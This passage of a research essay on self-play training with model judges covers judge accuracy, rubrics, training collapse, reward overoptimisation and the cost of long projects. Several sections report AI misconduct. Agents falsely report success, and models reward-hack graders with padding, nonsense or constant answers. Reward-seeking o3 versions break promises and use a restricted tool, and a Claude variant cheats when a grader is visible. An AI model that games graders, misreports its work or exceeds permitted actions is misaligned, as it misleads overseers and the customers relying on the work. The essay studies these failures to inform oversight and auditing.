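Unlike a maths answer, a long deliverable has many parts that can be wrong. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared a model judge's verdicts with human verdicts on 120 computer tasks, using the same checklists. The judge agreed with people on 92.2% of checklist items but on only 95 of the 120 complete tasks, or 79%. Hard-coded checks that read the state of the software agreed with people on 97.3% of items and 113 tasks. If errors were independent, a judge that is right on 92.2% of items would grade every item on a 20-item checklist correctly only about one time in five. The billing system would need a much longer checklist.

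Research on long reports usually measures how often a judge prefers the same report as an expert, rather than how often it accepts bad work. The two measures can be roughly compared by supposing that a judge sees one right answer and one wrong one, and guesses at random if it accepts both or rejects both. If it accepts a share s of right answers and a share w of wrong ones, it picks the right answer with probability (1 + s − w)/2. This is 75% for the useful judge in the example and 55% for the weak one.

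*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model set-ups as judges of research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing and other work. The texts averaged about 9,250 tokens (some 7,000 words). Accuracy averaged 56% across all models and ways of instructing them. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with reference material to consult, reached 67%. On a set of realistic research reports, the average was only 45%.

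On these figures, long deliverables look more like the weak case. The comparison is rough because two reports can be closer in quality than a right and a wrong answer, and because the benchmark counts missed ties, refusals and inputs too long for the model as errors. Newer judges may do better, but general ability didn't predict the ranking. Without extra guidance, GPT-5.2 scored 46% and the much smaller Qwen3-32B scored 55%. Accuracy fell with length on three of the six datasets and followed no common pattern on the others.

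Individual mistakes are easier to interpret than the averages. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation was uncertain. The response spent about 12,000 tokens on simulation in general and only a few sentences on the orientation. The judge gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. The judge could easily overrate a billing manual in the same way if it covered everything except the old customers' discounts.

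Experts also disagree with one another, which limits how accurate any judge can appear. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts rank research reports on computer science. The experts agreed with each other 55.0% of the time and with the model judge 51.6% of the time, so the judge predicted an expert's ranking almost as well as another expert did. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), the judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. That study used only ten pairs of AI-written research reports, so the plausible range for the judge's figure is wide, from 54% to 80%.

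Other results are favourable but less decisive:

- *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that GPT-5 agreed closely with experts on 32 reports about investments. Grading a single report had taken a person tens of hours in a preliminary trial.
- *AppellateGen* (2026) compared a judge with four legal experts on 50 appeal judgments. On whether the model had predicted the outcome correctly, agreement beyond chance was 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlations on other qualities ranged from 0.45, for consistency with the facts, to 0.77.
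- In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), annotators called 97.5% of a judge's scores reasonable. They saw the judge's scores and reasons before deciding, which makes agreement much easier than marking a report independently.

These studies suggest that a good model judge can approximate the opinion of another expert reader, at least on reports a person can read in one sitting. That would be enough for some training. But one expert's preference between two reports is a weak signal when experts agree only 55% to 60% of the time. None of these studies compared the judge's scores with how useful the work was to people who had used it for a month.

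An agent's own account of its finished work can also mislead a judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that report success when the state of the software shows they have failed. On one set of app tasks, such reports made up 75.8% of the failures of agents that explicitly announce completion. When people could review the same number of flagged runs, simple statistical classifiers found four to eight times as many of these cases as the best model judge. Judging how an agent worked is harder than judging the outcome. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), judges consistently agreed with people less about the process.

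Adding more judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading models share so many mistakes that they are worth only about two independent votes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge adds most when it reads evidence the worker didn't use. If the worker and the judge rely on the same outdated page of tax rules, the judge will approve the worker's error.

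### Rubrics written from a source document

A rubric gives the judge a list of specific criteria to mark instead of asking for one overall impression. If criterion k has the weight wₖ and the judge marks it bₖ = 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, the score is

g = Σ wₖbₖ / Σ wₖ

A billing manual that meets seven of ten equally weighted criteria scores 0.7. A model can use the same criteria to score eight manuals that share almost no sentences.

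In the tests by Chen and colleagues, rubrics raised accuracy from 55% to 71% on one set of research reports but lowered it on the content of scientific surveys and on medical reviews. Those rubrics came with the benchmark, whereas in self-play the model has to write its own.

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to grade work that has no answer key. The proposer starts from a Wikipedia article, searches for related material and writes an open-ended task, such as a summary, a plan or a question that needs a long answer. A frozen copy of the original model acts as judge. It checks that the task is clear and relevant to the article, then uses the article to write a rubric. The solver sees only the task and has to search for the information it needs. The judge scores the solver's answers against the rubric, and the proposer's reward is highest when the average score is 0.5.

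SCOPE therefore belongs on the documents rung. The model judges its own work, but when judging it has access to documents that it didn't have when solving the task. This is close to the condition that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends.

Kwan and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for three rounds. Average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks rose from 24.4 to 34.8, from 30.7 to 38.5 and from 37.7 to 43.1. For comparison, they trained the same models on about 9,000 curated prompts, with rubrics from stronger models, and the scores reached 33.4, 39.0 and 41.5. Training on self-made tasks and rubrics therefore worked slightly better for two models and slightly worse for the other. The models also improved by 7.8 to 13.8 points on short factual questions, which they weren't trained on. GPT-5.4-mini, which wasn't part of the training loop, graded the benchmarks,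 but its grades may reflect some of the same preferences as the judge's.

The most useful finding for longer work is that a small model affected scores more when it wrote the rubrics than when it applied them. Kwan and colleagues varied the size of the rubric writer and the grader separately. Changing the grader from 4 to 32 billion parameters moved the average score by 0.7 points. Replacing the 8-billion rubric writer with a 4-billion one lowered the score by 2.8 points, while a 32-billion writer raised it by 0.5. The smallest writer often left out the article's specific facts, so any answer on the right topic could pass. In terms of the earlier example, a vague rubric raises the share of wrong answers the grader accepts, and a better grader can't correct that. The test covered one round of training on one model, so these exact differences may not hold elsewhere.

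For the billing manual, "explains refunds" is a vague criterion. A specific one would state the refund due to a customer who cancels on the tenth of the month. To write it, the judge needs the company's refund rule. SCOPE gets such details from Wikipedia, but for an invented company the model would have to invent the rule too.

The system also needed protection against reward hacking. When Kwan and colleagues removed the checks on tasks, the proposer began to propose generic ones that had little to do with the article, and the model's score after three rounds was 37.4, just below its starting score. When they removed a penalty for length, the solver wrote longer and longer answers, shortening its private reasoning to make room, and its score fell to 32.8. The penalty begins at 1,024 tokens, and from 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, an answer keeps only 5% of its rubric score. This prevents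 padding, but it would also lower the score of a manual that needed to be long.

With a frozen judge, SCOPE kept improving for six rounds, but the gain per round shrank from 2.0 points in the first to 0.4 in the sixth. Its proposer had to keep adapting. When the proposer was frozen after round one, the solver gained only 0.8 points over the next two rounds, instead of 3.4.

### A judge that learns with the solver

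A frozen judge can limit how much the solver improves. Once the judge gives most of the solver's answers similar scores, the remaining differences increasingly reflect the judge's quirks, so the solver either learns little or learns to match those quirks.

J-Zero is the most direct attempt so far to raise that ceiling. Chu and colleagues train a proposer, a solver and a judge in turn. The proposer, which writes the tasks, trains for 5 steps. It earns more reward when the judge gives the solver's answers low scores, and is penalized for repetition and bad formatting. The system then keeps the tasks on which the solver's scores vary most, and the solver trains on them for 15 steps with the judge's score as its reward. The judge then trains for 8 steps on pairs of answers before the next round begins.

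Chu and colleagues train the judge on pairs of answers whose order should follow from how the answers were made, so that the judge isn't just learning from its own judgments. In a role-asymmetry pair, the solver's answer ranks above the proposer's attempt at the same task, because training has rewarded the solver for good answers and the proposer only for difficult tasks. In a subtask-amplification pair, the proposer divides the task into three to five parts, the solver answers each part, and the proposer combines the results. This combined answer ranks above one that the solver wrote in a single pass. The training pairs are split evenly between the two kinds.

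From these pairs the judge learns through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning scores into preferences. If the judge gives answers a and b the scores J(a) and J(b), the probability that a is better is

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(J(a) − J(b))))

Two pieces of work with equal scores each have a 50% probability of winning, and a one-point lead raises that to about 73%. Training adjusts the judge so that it gives the known winner a higher probability.

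Chu and colleagues report results on eleven benchmarks with checkable answers and three for open-ended writing and advice. Averaged over models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, J-Zero beat R-Zero, the better of the two methods it was compared with, by 4.2 points on the checkable benchmarks and 8.0 on the open-ended ones. J-Zero was still improving when the experiment ended after ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two. The table gives the scores for the 4-billion-parameter model.

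| Training | Checkable benchmarks | Open-ended benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The version with a frozen judge kept pace with the full J-Zero for about three rounds and then levelled off, ending 1.7 points lower on the checkable benchmarks and 4.4 points lower on the open-ended ones. This supports the proponents' third premise, that the judge can improve along with the solver. But most of J-Zero's gain over an untrained model didn't require the judge to learn, since the frozen-judge version achieved about four fifths of that gain on the checkable benchmarks and about three fifths on the open-ended ones.

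That frozen judge, Skywork-Reward-V2, was already very good. It is an 8-billion-parameter reward model that other researchers had trained on a large collection of preference data. Before J-Zero's first round it scored 92.6% on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, and ten rounds raised this to 94.0%. The experiment therefore shows that self-play can keep a capable judge useful as the solver changes, but not that a model can become a capable judge without human preferences. Chu and colleagues leave for future work a judge built from the same model as the other two roles.

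The improvement on RM-Bench is still encouraging because most of it came from the hard pairs, where accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. In these pairs, the better answer is written more plainly than the worse one, so a judge that was only learning to favor long or polished answers would have got worse at them.

A second experiment fits the idea of a ceiling less well. Chu and colleagues repeated the training with a 3-billion-parameter version of the judge. On open-ended tasks, the solver trained with this smaller judge frozen scored 19.6, against 16.4 for the solver trained with the frozen 8-billion-parameter judge. If the ceiling depended simply on the judge's size or general ability, the larger judge should have produced the better solver. Letting the judge learn helped at both sizes, but this may be partly because a changing judge is harder to exploit than a fixed one.

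The preference pairs were also less reliable than their construction suggests. Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model from outside the loop, to compare the answers in each pair. The solver's answer beat the proposer's 87.9% of the time in round one and about 66% later. The combined answer beat the single-pass one only 21.1% of the time in round one, so nearly four in five of those labels were backwards. It first won more than half of the comparisons in round four, and later won 70% to 80%. The learning judge began to pull ahead of the frozen one at about the point where this second kind of pair became trustworthy.

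The gains were uneven. About two thirds of the 4-billion-parameter model's open-ended improvement came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 6.2% to 28.6%. On the harder Arena-Hard tests, its win rate rose from 2.5% to 4.8% and from 0.9% to 2.2%. Other language models graded all of these tests. When Chu and colleagues started from a Llama model that had already learned to follow instructions, the open-ended average rose by only 0.35 points. The main experiments used base models, which lack that training, so part of their large gain may have come from learning to respond as an assistant.

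J-Zero's tasks are also short. Answers in training are limited to 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words. One published task is to write a project plan for an office monitoring system, with milestones, staff roles and rules for personal data. The judge scores the solver's plan, but nobody builds the system, so the score can't reflect whether the plan would have worked.

Making preference pairs from three-week projects would be much harder. Each role-asymmetry pair would need two complete billing systems. A subtask-amplification pair would need one system built in a single pass and another assembled from parts designed separately in different attempts. Nobody builds a billing system in a single pass, and if one part stored prices with tax and another without, the assembled system could easily be the worse of the two. J-Zero's early rounds show that dividing a task helps only when the solver can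 do the parts and the proposer can put them together. On short answers, a stronger model could detect the reversed labels. For a three-week project at the limit of what the best models can do, no stronger model would be available to check the labels.

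## Why self-graded training collapses, and what has prevented it

Training drift can affect any method of self-grading, but it is easiest to follow when a majority vote sets the reward. Suppose a solver calculates the same invoice total eight times. Five attempts add tax twice and reach €494, and three reach the correct €412. The five wrong attempts each get a reward of 1 and an advantage of about +0.77, while the three right ones get 0 and an advantage of about −1.29. The update makes €494 more likely, so it wins the next vote by a wider margin. Once all eight attempts give €494, they all get the maximum reward even though the answer is wrong. Every advantage is then zero, so more training on that invoice won't correct the error.

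*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, in general, training on majority votes pushes the probability of the solver's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. This helps when the answer is right, but on any single question the vote can only strengthen an answer the solver already favoured.

A worse failure is for the solver to give the same answer to every question. Its attempts would then agree perfectly, and this is easier to learn than science or accounting. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) documents a case in a 3-billion-parameter model after 846 steps of training on science questions. Asked how much sugar was needed for a solution of a certain strength, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave its final answer as 0. Asked for the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right expression and again answered 0.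 The model could still do the science, but its final answers no longer depended on its working. All its attempts earned the full reward because they all ended in 0.

### From improvement to collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) followed this process from start to finish in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on existing problems, using the majority answer among its 32 attempts as the answer key, and compared it with the same model trained on the real answers. On two of the three problem sets, the self-trained model's best score on separate competition tests matched the other model's. On the hardest set, which had 17,398 problems, it matched the other model at first but peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of that model's final score. Its accuracy then fell sharply as its reward jumped. By the end it was writing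 nearly random text followed by a stock answer.

The model roughly doubled its original accuracy on all three sets before any collapse. Agreement also doesn't always end in collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on only 30 competition problems, it settled on one answer to each and stopped changing, and its accuracy stayed high. They suspect that a steady supply of new problems pushes a model towards a single answer for everything. If they are right, self-play could encourage collapse, because its purpose is to supply new problems.

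A fast rise in agreement among a model's attempts can be a warning sign of collapse. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement rose much faster when a model trained on votes than when it trained on true answers, without a matching gain in accuracy. Agreement can be measured without an answer key, but the signal is ambiguous because agreement also rises when a model is really learning.

Shafayat and colleagues tested three ways to prevent the collapse. The simplest was to stop training early. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test, so holding back 1% of the problems, about 174, with their real answers was enough to show when to stop. But this method depends on outside grading. For three-week projects, an agent would have to complete the equivalent of about 21,000 hours of skilled work at each check, and people would have to judge the results. A smaller sample might be enough,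 but it would still need outside grading.

The second remedy was to collect all the votes from the original model before training began. This kept training stable and worked about as well as updating the votes during training. But proponents hope the judge will improve along with the solver, and fixed votes prevent that.

The third remedy was to train only on the one-third of problems where the model's attempts agreed most, which can be chosen without labels. This delayed the collapse beyond three passes through the data, and the model did about as well as one trained on the real answers to the full set. But the remedy conflicts with systems such as R-Zero, which favour questions that split the solver's attempts because those should teach it most, even though its majority answer is least reliable on them.

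*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys other safeguards, such as taking labels from a slowly updated copy of the model and intervening before a wrong majority answer becomes entrenched. These reduce the problem, but the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

### What the task gate prevents

People supplied the questions in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, but in self-play the model writes those too. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering the questions mattered more than the choice of reward. The experiments used one 4-billion-parameter model as both proposer and solver on Absolute Zero's task of predicting a program's output. The filter, called a task gate, runs each program twice and admits it only if it works and gives the same output both times. With the gate off, any task in a readable format enters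 training.

The solver was rewarded either for matching Python's output or for agreement among its 16 attempts. Under the agreement reward, if 12 attempts gave the same answer, each of them earned 12/16. The proposer earned more when the solver did badly, judged against either Python's output or the output the proposer had claimed. Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight possible combinations. They then repeated those seven in a small invented language, with 15 operators and programs that always produce a single integer, to check that quirks of Python weren't responsible for the results.

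| What scores the proposer's tasks | What scores the solver | Gate | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Python or interpreter | Python or interpreter | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Python or interpreter | Own agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Proposer's own claims | Own agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Python or interpreter | Python or interpreter | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
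| Proposer's own claims | Python or interpreter | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Python or interpreter | Own agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Proposer's own claims | Own agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every run with the gate improved greatly and every run without it collapsed. Within about 200 steps, the self-graded solvers were giving themselves full marks while getting almost everything wrong, as the invoice example would suggest. The gap between their own scores and their true accuracy reached about 1.0, the largest possible.

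The solvers that Python scored collapsed for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output could change between runs, for example because Python can print a set's items in a different order each time. A correct prediction of one run could be wrong for the next, so the reward became noise. The invented language has no such programs, and there the solvers with an outside check stayed near their starting level even without the gate. Pu and colleagues' conclusion that no reward is enough without a gate therefore applies to environments where tasks can be ambiguous, which include three-week projects.

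The gains in the invented language are less convincing than the collapses. Each score there comes from 150 test questions, so chance alone could move it by about 8 points either way. The gated runs gained only 7 to 10 points, while the falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are far too large to be noise.

In Python, a self-graded solver without a gate collapsed sooner when the proposer had access to the truth than when it relied on its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the grounded proposer paradox and suggest that a better-informed proposer writes cleaner tasks, on which the solver's attempts agree sooner. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their other argument, that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. In the invented language, the run with the better-informed proposer also ended higher, at 0.38 against 0.18. Still, the Python result is a good reason not to assume that grounding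 one part of the loop makes the other parts safer.

### How much a gate can let through

Next, Pu and colleagues let the gate admit a fixed share of the tasks that had failed its check, while both roles relied on the model's own answers. When it admitted 5% of them, the gap between self-assigned and true scores on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on test questions fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy was still 0.651 at 20%, but it dropped to 0.004 at 40%.

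A broader test, which included easier and less closely related questions, did not show the collapse at 40%. The model scored 0.329 on it, slightly above its starting score of 0.313, so anyone who followed only this test would have thought that training was working.

The collapse also came earlier than theory predicts for a fixed set of tasks. There, training with an unreliable checker should still help as long as

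share of good items accepted − share of bad items accepted > 0

With a leak of 40%, the gate admits every good task and 40% of the bad ones, so the difference between the two rates is 0.6, well above the limit. Pu and colleagues' explanation is that a bad task in self-play harms both the solver, by misleading it, and the proposer, by influencing what it writes next.

Waiting before relaxing the gate didn't help. In a run where the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%, accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the gate stayed strict. Oddly, it was also much lower than the 0.668 reached when the gate leaked 5% from the start, so individual runs may vary a good deal.

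The strict gate kept training stable, but performance still plateaued. The run that Python scored throughout improved quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly until about step 440 as the solver reused old tasks, and then stopped improving. By the late stages of gated training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks were entering the pool, mainly because few were at the right difficulty. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

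Proponents and sceptics can both cite this experiment. With the gate on, a model that graded itself reached 0.67, close to the 0.71 it reached when Python did the grading, so a self-consistency reward doesn't have to end in collapse. But the gate worked by running the code, so the choice of tasks depended on information from outside the model even though the rewards didn't use a verifier.

An open-ended project has no obvious equivalent of running a program twice. A gate for billing briefs could ask two copies of the model to list what the brief requires and reject it if the lists differ, but this is still voting, and both copies might miss the same contradiction. R-Zero's gate also relies on agreement, and the model's performance still declined after three rounds. A gate could instead load an invented company's records into real accounting software and reject briefs whose figures don't add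 up. That would catch some impossible projects, but not a brief that omits who may approve a refund.

Research on self-correction has also moved toward using outside signals. In their survey of self-improvement, Chen and colleagues report that almost every new system in which a model criticises its own work now bases the criticism on such a signal, for example a program's output or a retrieved document. They describe this as a retreat from autonomy that made the systems more reliable.

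### Collapse with an outside checker

Training can also collapse when the grading comes from outside the model. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems, with a reward of 1 if its code passed an outside check and 0 if it failed. In one 200-step run, the success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell almost to zero. Shorter runs with two model sizes and several random seeds showed the same rise and fall. The checker and the kind of task stayed the same during these runs. Lin interprets this as training first strengthening useful habits, then narrowing the model to a few brittle patterns that happened to earn rewards.

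Penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point, a common precaution, didn't help here. After three stages of 50 steps, the two versions with a penalty succeeded 8% and 0% of the time, compared with 22% for the version without one. Going back to an earlier copy of the model worked much better. Twenty more training steps from the copy saved at step 50 ended with a success rate of 81%, while twenty from the copy saved at step 150 ended at 0%.

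Lin turned this into a stopping rule. It carries the best copy from each stage into the next and limits the new stage to three steps more than the last one needed to reach its peak. After ten short stages, the final success rate averaged 22.2% with the rule (three runs) and 11.8% without it (five runs), though the runs are few and the plausible ranges overlap. Those runs used a simpler algorithm than GRPO, which did almost as well without a stopping rule, at 20.7%. GRPO with the rule reached 17.0%, because one of three runs collapsed in its final stage.

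Lin's rule depends on a score that falls when the model gets worse. In Shafayat and colleagues' self-graded run, the reward rose during the collapse, so the same rule would have kept the worst copy of the model and discarded the best. Stopping early can protect self-graded training only if someone supplies outside grades. Lin's experiment also weakens a simple version of the middle view, since real checks on the answers were not enough to keep training stable.

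### Optimising against a judge

Training against a judge that gives scores can fail more gradually. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained language models against a learned judge, then measured the true quality of the results with a larger judge that stood in for people. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed

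R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is how far training has moved the model from its starting point (the square root of a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The constant α sets the early rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly the judge's errors eat into it. The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d, which is zero at

d* = e^(α/β − 1)

At this peak the true score is βd*. It falls back to its starting value at d = e^(α/β), which is always about 2.7 times as far from the start as the peak. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the true score peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7 and returns to its starting value when d is about 7.4. If a better judge halves β, the peak moves out to a d of about 20 and rises to 5.0. The judge's score can keep rising after the true score has peaked.

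The formula describes smaller models from 2022 and a judge that never changes, so it can't predict where today's systems will peak. But it shows how a better judge can postpone the decline without preventing it. Finding the peak also required a second judge that training could not influence.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, argued in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that training against a model judge will almost certainly find inputs that fool it, because the judge has billions of parameters. He described a run in which a model's reward for solving maths problems suddenly became perfect. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into strings such as "dhdhdhdh". The judge's training data had contained nothing like this, and it happened to score these solutions as fully correct. Karpathy thought such training might work for ten or twenty steps, but not for hundreds.

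Karpathy considered the obvious fix, which is to show the judge the nonsense, labeled as wrong, and then continue training. He expected the corrected judge to have new blind spots, though he allowed that each correction might make the next blind spot harder to find.

Later experiments suggest that his estimate of ten or twenty steps was too pessimistic, at least for short tasks. J-Zero's solver was still improving after 150 steps against a judge that was also learning, and against a frozen judge it levelled off instead of collapsing. A specialised judge trained on many human preferences may be harder to fool than a general model asked for a mark. But a three-week deliverable has far more places where the judge could miss a fault, and the fault can look plausible, such as a wrong refund rule explained confidently in a manual.

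### Models that learn what the grader wants

A small model finds a judge's blind spots by trial and error, but a more capable one may also reason about what the judge rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model will do honest work if the grader rewards honest work, so reward-seeking is not the same as reward hacking. In that case, nobody can tell the model apart from one that does what its developers want.

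To separate the two, the researchers gave two copies of one model opposite beliefs by training them on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's texts said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's texts said the reverse. Both copies then took the same test, in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool but can't finish the task without it. If one copy breaks the promise much more often than the other, beliefs about the grader are influencing the model's behaviour.

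They ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the difference had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

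The pattern was similar but less uniform in 14 coding tests where the grader and another authority preferred different styles of code. The grader's influence tended to grow during training while the other authorities' influence changed little, so o3 had not simply become more obedient in general. OpenAI has also reported that o3 and newer models reasoned more about matters outside the task, such as how they would be graded, as capability training progressed.

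These were not self-play systems, and the versions tested had not received the safety training given to released models. But self-play could make the problem worse, because a solver may be unusually good at predicting what the judge will rate highly when the judge is a copy of it or a closely related model.

More varied training often stops a model from relying on a shortcut, because the shortcut fails on some of the new tasks. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this will work for reward-seeking, since a model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards earns full reward on every task. The blog post *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

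The post shows how this could happen in a simplified model. In each environment, the expected reward is

pS + (1 − p)L

where p is the probability that a rollout involves reasoning about the reward, S is the average reward when it does, and L is the average when it doesn't. If S is greater than L, training raises p. The model then assumes that skills learned in one environment help little in others, while the habit of reasoning about reward carries over. Every added environment therefore strengthens the habit more than it strengthens any local skill. In the simulations, even a very rare habit won if there were enough environments, and the rarer it was at the start, the more environments it needed.

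The argument suggests a problem for self-play. A good proposer invents companies with different customers, software and tax rules, but the same judge scores the work in all of them, so knowing what the judge likes is the one skill that helps everywhere. The prediction also matters for training with verifiers. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, describes the labs' main bet as training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments.

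Readers of the blog post made the good objection that arithmetic and many honest skills also carry over from one environment to another, so variety should favour those too. The post's author accepts that several of the assumptions are unrealistic. In experiments on small language models, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also found that a trait associated with reward can't spread unless some rollouts already show it. A developer who completely removed reward-seeking before training would therefore be safe from this mechanism, but the o3 results suggest that capable models start with some reward-seeking.

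Developers may also be able to predict which behaviours will spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) forecasts a behaviour's spread from how common it is before reinforcement learning and how much reward it earns. These forecasts were more accurate than those based on starting frequency alone, and changing the reward suppressed misbehaviour as predicted. However, the method can only penalise faults that the reward detects, and a model that judges its own work may miss the faults that need penalising.

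Good behaviour can spread as well. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained a model on realistic scenarios chosen to encourage beneficial traits. Its behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the training areas, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning must make models worse. But a reward-seeking model could also score well on benchmarks if it recognised what they measured.

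In an Anthropic experiment described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the most faulty and exploitable tasks they could find. It learned to cheat on graded tasks but behaved normally elsewhere. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, it did things it otherwise refused to do. Even this narrow problem matters for commercial projects, which have many visible graders. A billing system usually comes with acceptance tests, and an agent with this habit might work to pass them even if that harmed the customer.

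### Checking from outside

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the o3 research, Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for reward-seeking during training, not only after release. Outside auditors have begun to get the access this requires. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let six people from Apollo Research work inside the company for four months. They will assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to work against their developers. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will publish its conclusions. He says OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. He welcomes the arrangement but argues that it gives Apollo less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

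By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing in public about how much Apollo could see. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alexander Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of limiting the assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the offer. He said the assessors had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither named a request that OpenAI had refused.

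The collapse experiments suggest what auditing self-play would require. In Lin's 200-step run, the best copy of the model came 150 steps before the final one, so auditors would need copies saved throughout training. In Pu and colleagues' run with a 5% leak, the training records already showed a large gap between self-assigned and true scores while the test results still looked normal. Auditors could have detected that gap early, but only because they could find the right answer by running each program, whereas for a billing system they would have to get it from the bookkeeper.

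## What changes when a task takes weeks

Even an accurate judge would not be enough to train a model on three-week projects. The solver learns from differences between its attempts, so it has to succeed sometimes, and success is rare on long projects. Each attempt at a long project also takes more compute and gives the solver more time to go wrong.

### Rare success and its price

Suppose a reliable judge simply passes or fails each billing system. If the solver succeeds with probability p and makes G attempts, all of them get the same reward with probability

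p^G + (1 − p)^G

The solver learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. With a solve rate of 2% and eight attempts per group, this happens 85% of the time, almost always because all eight fail. The solver would need about 149 attempts per group to reduce that to 5%. The number of attempts needed is roughly inversely proportional to the solve rate, so at 0.2% it would be about 1,500.

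On short maths problems, 149 attempts cost very little. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives a rough price for long projects. The agent it describes spent $2,600 on a single attempt at one programming task. At that rate, 149 attempts at one training task would cost about $387,000.

The true figure could be much lower. The same article describes a model that rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit in 14 hours for $251, a job that would take an engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. At that price, 149 attempts would cost about $37,000. A lab that runs its own model may also pay less than an outside customer. A lab with many projects also doesn't have to learn from every one. It could make eight attempts at each, for $20,800 per project, and accept that only about one group of eight in seven contains a success. It would then spend about $139,000 on average for each group with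 at least one success, though most of those groups would contain only one.

On the other hand, the estimate leaves out the cost of judging 149 billing systems, finding tasks at the right difficulty and running the training update itself. It also leaves out how long training would take. Attempts can run in parallel, but each update normally has to wait for the attempts before it to finish. J-Zero updated its solver 150 times, which would take nearly eight years if each update had to wait for 19-day attempts. A lab could overlap the rounds by training on attempts that an older copy of the model began, but those attempts would then reflect how the older copy behaved, which may differ from how the current model behaves.

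When an attempt succeeds, the solver still has to learn what caused the success. In a group of eight attempts with one success, GRPO gives the successful attempt an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. Each attempt's advantage applies equally to everything the agent did during the project. A good question to the bookkeeper in the successful attempt therefore gets the same credit as two days of work on a feature nobody needed. An attempt that failed on the first day gets the same penalty as one that failed only at the last test.

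The introduction to *Eric Jang*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with a robotics researcher, contrasts simple reinforcement learning for language models with AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. AlphaGo's search suggests a better action at every move, while simple reinforcement learning requires working out which of more than 100,000 tokens led to the right answer.

### Partial credit from saved states

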